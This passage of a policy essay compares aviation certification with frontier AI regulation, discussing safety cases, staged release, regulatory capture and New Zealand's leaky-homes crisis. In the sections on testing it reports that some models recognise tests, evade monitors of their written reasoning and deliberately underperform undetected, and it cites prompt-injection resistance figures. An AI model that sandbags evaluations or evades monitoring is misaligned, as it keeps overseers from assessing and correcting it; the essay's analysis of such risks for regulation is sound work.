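| No accepted method | Its safeguards match the model's hacking ability | Judge the evidence, and prove a breach if it wants to impose a fine |
| Fixed test | It ran the test correctly and scored below the limit | Presume compliance unless it can show that the model is dangerous anyway |
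| Saturated test | It meets the objective in some other way | Show that the test no longer works, and withdraw it |
| Release to defenders | It has vetted the users, can detect stolen access, and gains enough safety from the delay | Approve, reject or add conditions, for this developer only |
| General release | Important flaws have been repaired, and the safeguards withstand attacks by the public | Check the evidence, with help from outside testers |
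| Staged release as an accepted method | It follows the published conditions | Monitor the results and revise the conditions |

Aviation regulators usually judge an alternative method by comparing it with the published one. That comparison would be useless when the published AI test has stopped working, so the developer would have to show directly that it met the rule's objective.

Staged release has become fairly common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company first released the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. A regulator could learn from these releases and publish conditions for later ones, such as how to vet users and what share of serious flaws maintainers must repair before general release.

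Outside testers can find a weakness in a frontier model and get it fixed within weeks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before release. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. However, OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, and no regulator had to decide whether the result was good enough.

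### Accident data and acceptable risk

Even with fast checks, a regulator would lack the kind of accident record that aviation's limits were based on. Such a record would be hard to collect because each new model may behave differently from the models that produced the existing data.

Large simulations help, but they can't rule out rare failures. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if a model made no serious mistake in 54,000 independent tasks, the 3 ÷ *n* formula would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about one in 18,000. Over a million similar tasks a day, that bound would still allow about 56 serious failures.

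There is also no agreed limit to compare such a number with. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides for itself when it has "sufficiently" minimised a risk. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A regulator could replace that discretion with a public limit, but its first limit would rest more on judgement than on data.

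### Open-ended use and deliberate attack

Aircraft engineers know roughly where their product will operate. But a frontier model can write a poem, run a company's computers or help with laboratory work, and customers can connect it to tools that its developer never tested. Schuett and colleagues stress that tools and better instructions can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. A finding that a model is safe may therefore stop being true even if the model hasn't changed.

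Aircraft safety assessments also mostly treat failures as random, and separate security rules cover sabotage. Attacks are not random, because attackers look for the weakest point and try again. OpenAI reported that the rate at which its models resisted malicious instructions hidden in material they read rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would now need about 330 attempts for an even chance of getting through, up from about 18.

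That is a big improvement, but an automated attacker can make 330 attempts quickly and learn from each failure, though other safeguards might block the account first. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how well the whole system withstands a determined attacker with a realistic budget, and the result will change as attackers get better tools.

### Danger before release

An unfinished airliner poses little risk to the public until it flies, but a frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. In August 2026, about two weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, according to eWeek.

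For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its work with tools and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Legal compliance documents may cover less than these practices do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses California's law and the EU AI Act. It applies its risk process to models deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

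A law that copied aircraft certification too closely would require a check just before a model's release, which could be months too late. The binding objective would have to apply during training and internal use, with separate checks before each stage.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aircraft parts, some AI models can tell when people are testing them, and may behave differently as a result. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card for OpenAI's newer model, which showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

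A model that breaks into a well-protected computer during a test clearly has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. An accepted method that grants a presumption of compliance for a low score would therefore depend on the less reliable result.

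Mowshowitz expects that monitoring a model's written reasoning will soon have little value where it matters. OpenAI is less pessimistic, noting that its findings came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. On either view, there is reason to use several kinds of evidence. Regulators could ask for tests based on real work, records of behaviour after release, and research on the model's internal workings, so that a model that recognised one test would not invalidate the whole assessment.

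### What guidance for small networks can offer

Aviation's new guidance for machine learning solves only some of these problems, because EASA, the FAA and the joint committee have concentrated on models with narrow tasks and fixed weights. Its useful practices include keeping test data separate from training data, recording where the data came from, assessing every new version, and putting conventional safeguards around a model. These would also suit frontier AI, whose developers generally fix a model's weights before release.

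EASA's grid of operating conditions would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything people might ask it to do. For most questions about a frontier model's behaviour, there is also no conventional program to check the answers against, whereas there was one for Collins's network.

Speed is also a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than five months after previewing GPT-5.6, so a procedure as slow as the one for Collins's network would not have been completed for one model before its successors appeared.

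### Safety cases as an alternative method

A safety case could cope with much of this variety because the developer chooses the evidence and explains why it is sufficient. For the hacking objective, its argument might consist of five claims:

1. The developer knows what the model can do, based on new tests and expert attacks.
2. Only vetted people can reach the version without safeguards.
3. The safeguards prevent serious misuse by everyone else.
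4. The model cannot escape from its test environment.
5. Staff would notice a failure and stop the model in time.

Setting the claims out like this helps reviewers find weak points and see how uncertainty accumulates. If the model can hide its abilities, for example, the first claim is doubtful, however good the access controls are. If all five claims must be true and each independently has a 95% chance, the whole argument has only a 77% chance. Developers can raise those odds by making safeguards overlap, so that staff can still stop an attack if the safeguards against misuse fail.

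OpenAI has moved towards this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI says that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release.

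This addresses the danger before release better than a single approval at the end would. But seven weeks is a short time to turn an aspiration into a reliable method, and OpenAI both writes the argument and judges whether it is good enough. The Nimrod crash gives regulators good reason to want the power to reject a safety case and the expertise to know when to do so.

They would also need to keep each case up to date. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra system card on three dates in the month of its release. One amendment added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A regulator that had approved the model on the original text would have had to consider whether the new wording changed its decision.

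Safety cases work best when the regulator sets a few of the requirements. It could insist on isolated training, access for outside testers, and a secret hacking test recently written by its own staff. The developer could still argue for new safeguards, but reviewers would not have to rely only on evidence the developer had selected.

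## How capture and rigidity arise, and what limits them

A developer that picks the evidence for its own safety case can make weak safeguards look adequate. A regulator that keeps accepting such cases may be captured, meaning it ends up serving the industry instead of the public. But if the regulator prescribes every test, the rules may become too rigid and force companies to keep running tests that no longer reveal anything. Layered rules are exposed to both problems because they depend heavily on guidance that companies help to write and regulators have to keep up to date.

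### What would prove capture

Critics often allege capture when a rule suits an industry, but good rules can suit an industry too. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic should:

1. give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
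2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Suppose a regulator's draft guidance calls for 200 hours of expert attacks on a model before release, and the final version calls for 50. A critic who blames capture would have to explain why the public needs the longer test, then find evidence that developers pressed for the cut and probably brought it about. The charge of capture would fail if independent testers had told the regulator that they found almost every flaw in the first 50 hours.

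Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airlines' routes and fares, comes closest, but they have doubts even about that case. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". The known facts about lobbying over the EU code of practice do not meet it, and David Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan is only a prediction, since no policy has changed yet. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are more common. Their standard is fair for accusing an agency, but legislators designing a new agency can reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence.

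Whether a captured regulation is worth keeping depends on the degree of capture. Under what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation does less good than it should but is still better than nothing. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and object that critics tend to jump from any sign of capture to calls for abolition.

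### Why guidance is easier to bend than a statute

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI has all three. Officials who realise they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the developers.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how this influence works. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of the information that reaches officials. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions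 about how capture could happen, and they would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

Companies have an advantage in the lower layer because fewer people watch it, especially in the United States, where agencies need not consult the public on guidance. Companies have no reason to challenge lenient guidance, and the people it was supposed to protect may never hear of it. Neil Eisner, formerly a senior lawyer at the Transportation Department, was interviewed for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) and had never heard of a public-interest group joining an individual enforcement case there. But such groups took part when the department consulted on new guidance, so that is probably the best time to involve them.

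Courts provide some protection. A federal appeals court struck down guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had committed itself not to act against food contaminated below certain levels. But Parrillo found that agencies often responded to such rulings by adding stronger disclaimers to their guidance rather than consulting the public. The rulings also mean that an American AI regulator could not safely create a firm presumption of compliance through guidance alone, so Congress would have to authorise one.

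*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, which complicates the idea that companies win by flooding officials with technical material. Trade associations cited laws at more than three times the businesses' rate, which suggests that companies may leave the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

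But citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because a company can give officials unpublished test results or meet them in person without citing anything. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and they conclude only that there is little support for capture through public comments alone.

### How a voluntary method becomes compulsory

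Parrillo interviewed 135 officials, company representatives and campaigners in eight fields of American regulation. Many companies felt overwhelming pressure to follow officially optional guidance. The pressure came mostly from how Congress had designed the regulation, and seldom from officials trying to evade the procedures for binding rules.

The pressure to follow guidance was strongest where a company needed approval before it could sell a product. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants", and then "do it and don't argue". If a company asks to run a different kind of study from the one in the guidance, the FDA often replies that it may, but that whether the study is acceptable will be "a review issue". The company then learns whether the FDA will accept the study only after paying for it.

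The same calculation could apply to an AI developer. Suppose its own test would save $2 million, but the regulator might reject the test and delay the model's release by a month, at a cost of $50 million. With a 10% chance of rejection, the expected loss is $5 million, so the developer uses the published test. It would gain from proposing its own test only if the chance of rejection were below 4%.

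Neither the EU nor the American states require approval before release, so this pressure is weaker there. But Parrillo found other pressures that would affect frontier developers. A company under constant supervision expects to break some rule eventually, so it follows guidance to build up goodwill. Its compliance staff's careers also depend on good relations with the regulator. The EU's AI Office deals repeatedly with a small number of developers, so both pressures are likely to be strong.

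Insurers and auditors could add to the rigidity. Brundage suggests that AI companies could pay lower insurance premiums if they met a higher safety standard, and wants some private requirements to match the official standards while others differ. Matching requirements would give companies more reason to follow the standard, but would also make it harder to improve. A company with a better test would have to persuade its insurer, auditor and customers as well as the regulator.

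Officials have their own reasons to refuse exceptions. If they let one company depart from the guidance, its competitors complain of favouritism or ask for the same treatment. Several of Parrillo's interviewees also said that staff who had helped write a document felt a "sense of ownership" and were reluctant to depart from it.

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also prefer to keep it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the workplace limit on cotton dust once they had met it. He argued that they stopped because the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American rules could explain the same facts. Capture is often hard to distinguish from rigidity in such cases, and either way the unchanged rule hinders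 a newcomer with a better method.

### How often companies propose alternatives

There is little data on how rarely companies use alternative methods. EASA keeps a list of those that national aviation authorities have accepted, but warns that it may be incomplete. The list also can't show how many proposals the authorities refused, or how many companies never proposed one.

The known examples of alternative means of compliance are mostly modest. Transport Malta's list, *Alternative Means of Compliance (EASA IRs AltMoCs)*, includes one on familiarisation flights for cabin crew and another on when airlines publish staff rosters. These may be useful to the airlines concerned, but they are little evidence that the procedure can handle new technology.

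An AI regulator could easily collect and publish better figures: how many alternative methods companies proposed each year, how many it approved or refused, and how long it took to decide. If almost nobody applied, or only the largest companies succeeded, the published methods would in practice be mandatory for most companies.

### When regulators cannot measure the result

Performance-based rules set goals and leave the methods to companies. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) argues that such rules work only if regulators can make sure that companies achieve the required performance. Regulators could measure exhaust gases accurately, but for years they missed that Volkswagen's cars were cheating on emissions tests. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) recommends that regulators compare the approach with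 the alternatives, including how they would enforce each one, rather than rejecting it.

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes one alternative, which is to require a company to plan how it will meet a public goal, such as food safety. A cannery might have to identify where bacteria could survive, set a minimum cooking temperature, monitor it, and record what staff did when the temperature fell too low. The approach is useful when inspectors can't easily measure safety in the finished product and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all.

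American state laws on frontier AI are mainly of this type, since they require developers to write safety frameworks and follow them. This approach is understandable when nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly. But inspectors can check paperwork more easily than safety, so a company with an excellent plan may still produce a dangerous model. A regulator therefore needs the power to reject an inadequate plan.

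### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Builders could follow official accepted methods or propose alternatives, which a local council or private certifier could approve if satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that they met the code. For rain, the code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. The official method for verifying that windows, doors and cladding met this requirement was nine lines long.

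From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style became popular, with balconies, flat plaster-like cladding and no eaves. Rain got in through the joints and often could not drain out, so it rotted the frames, which from 1995 builders often made from untreated timber. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had problems. The firm's consensus figure was 42,000 homes, which it estimated would cost NZ$11.3 billion to repair.

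In 2002 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, asked three investigators to find out what had gone wrong. In *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) blamed a combination of causes. Designs had become more complicated, many workers did not know how to seal the buildings, and a large site could have more than 50 subcontractors with nobody clearly responsible for the whole building. Some councils judged their staff by how many permits they issued and how quickly.

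The procedure for approving new products had also broken down. The law let the Authority accredit a product after an independent assessment. Councils then had to accept the product, and the law protected them from liability. But manufacturers found accreditation slow and expensive, and by August 2002 the Authority had granted only 11, none of them for cladding.

Manufacturers instead used unofficial appraisals, mostly from BRANZ, a research organisation partly funded by a levy on building. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether the systems kept out the weather. Councils seldom questioned the appraisals because they lacked the resources to investigate and their lawyers said an appraisal was sufficient. In effect, councils treated the appraisals as an accepted method without the regulator's approval.

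Designers complained that alternative methods were hard to get approved, so they used the official ones more often than they should have. For cladding, however, the investigators concluded that approval had become "too easy". The system was both rigid and lax, and how strictly a council treated a proposal could depend more on whether it came with a certificate than on how risky it was.

There is not enough evidence to call this capture. The investigators described strong commercial pressure but did not show that the industry had deliberately steered the Authority. They put more emphasis on the Authority's weakness, finding that it had too few staff and too little authority, according to excerpts from the report's final section published by Laxon in the *New Zealand Herald*. Legislators had also dropped a compulsory guarantee scheme for new houses from the original plan, so developers could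 dissolve their companies after finishing a project and leave the owners with the repairs.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, question the usual conclusion that the performance-based code caused the failure. Layton points out that the NZ$11.3 billion is a repair bill, not the net cost of the reform. The bill is NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and a full account would also count the benefits of cheaper and more innovative building. Vancouver had a similar crisis under a different code, with leaks in more than half of about 800 apartment complexes.

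The investigators recommended more detailed accepted methods for keeping out water and a proper procedure for judging alternatives, rather than a return to the old system. This is a reasonable compromise for AI too, if the regulator can afford to run the procedure. If it can't, companies will look elsewhere for a certificate that is easier to get.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a regulator to reconsider a method even when nobody complains. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most regulations made by ministers and agencies lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them. But staff have to spend time renewing rules that work well, and each renewal gives companies another chance to argue for something weaker.

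Ten years would be far too long between reviews of an AI test, but a deadline every six months could overwhelm a small agency. Letting only the presumption of compliance expire would be safer. A developer could then keep using the old test while the regulator worked on a replacement, but would have to show that the test still provided useful evidence. That would encourage developers to help replace a bad test, though it would cost them money whenever the regulator was late in renewing a good one.

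### Reviews after incidents and failed tests

Some North American governments reacted to leaking walls faster than New Zealand did. In March 1996 North Carolina adopted guidelines that effectively ended the use of one type of foam cladding without drainage, and from 1997 it required internal drainage. New Zealand's regulator did not appoint its investigators until 2002. A rule requiring a review after serious failures abroad might have saved many homes.

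Such reviews come only after harm has occurred, and they depend on the regulator hearing about it. Hunn and colleagues found that most disputes over leaking homes ended in private settlements, many confidential. An AI regulator would therefore need mandatory incident reports, and should also review a method when its tests stop working. For instance, it could review a hacking test once three models had scored above 90%. But without a limit on how often such reviews happened, staff could spend all their time on them.

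### Interim guidance and public comment

Interim guidance lets a regulator respond before it finishes a permanent text, but companies may treat it as final. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval for a product almost always follow FDA guidance while it is still in draft. The companies may have designed expensive studies around the draft by the time the public has commented on it.

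Faster revision leaves less time to hear from people outside the industry. EASA's consultation on recognising DO-178C took three months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about eight months as a useful test, and a three-month consultation would take up more than a third of that time. Cutting the consultation to two weeks would keep the guidance more current but favour companies with full-time policy staff over university researchers and small charities.

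The regulator could put urgent guidance into force immediately and take comments while it applied. The guidance would lapse after six months unless the regulator published a final version that answered the comments. This would work best for guidance that tightened safeguards. If the regulator wanted to relax a test, it should normally consult first, because the public would otherwise bear the risk while comments were being considered. Developers would object, with some justification, that this makes overly cautious guidance slower to correct.

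### Published reasons

Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", under which an agency publishes its reasons whenever it lets a company depart from guidance, and treats later similar cases the same way. Competitors can then use the new method, and outsiders can see whether the agency is making too many lenient exceptions.

In a related example, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, issue "no-action letters", in which they tell a company that they will not recommend enforcement against a particular transaction. The letters have little legal force, but the Commission appears never to have acted against a company that relied on one in good faith. Many securities lawyers treat the letters as a source of law.

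That makes the system predictable, but accumulated exceptions can become another set of rigid rules. Writing good reasons also takes time, and requests pile up if a senior official has to approve each one. For frontier AI, publishing the details of an accepted safeguard could show attackers how to defeat it. The regulator might publish the objective, the type of evidence and its main reasons, but give the technical details only to vetted reviewers.

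### Paying public-interest experts

California's utilities regulator reimburses groups that represent customers if they contribute substantially to one of its decisions. Utility customers pay for this through their bills. The scheme lets these groups hire experts to respond to the companies' experts, although the groups have to cover their own costs until the regulator pays.

An AI regulator could do the same for its consultations, or fund permanent seats on standards committees. This could improve the evidence, since Tran and colleagues found that civil society groups already cite more sources than companies do. But more participants can slow agreement, which increases the risk of rigidity. The regulator might also favour groups that rarely criticise it, so a separate body should choose whom to fund.

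### Independent testing

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with emissions-measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed the official laboratory test. Their work helped to expose the company's fraud. The New Zealand appraisals show that an outside organisation's certificate is much less useful if nobody tests what matters.

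Independent testers of AI need access to models, computing power and sometimes dangerous information, which costs money and creates security risks. If every laboratory runs the same published test, the results are easy to compare, but developers can train their models to pass it. Secret tests that change often are harder to game, but developers can't easily prepare for them or show that the tester made a mistake. A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing each secret test after retiring it.

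### Staff and pay

All these measures need capable officials. New Zealand's building regulator had too few staff, and some people told the investigators it should have received more of the levy money collected on its behalf, partly to hire more people. An AI regulator also has to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Recruits from the laboratories bring expertise but may also bring loyalty to their former employers. If the regulator bans them from returning to the industry for several years, fewer good candidates will apply.

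Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees that pay for more reviewers, and in return it has accepted targets for how fast it reviews new drugs. Reviews became faster, but the FDA negotiates the targets with the industry every few years, and critics worry that the agency has come to depend on the companies' money. An AI regulator could collect fees without negotiating with the industry if the legislature set the fees and let the regulator decide how to spend them.
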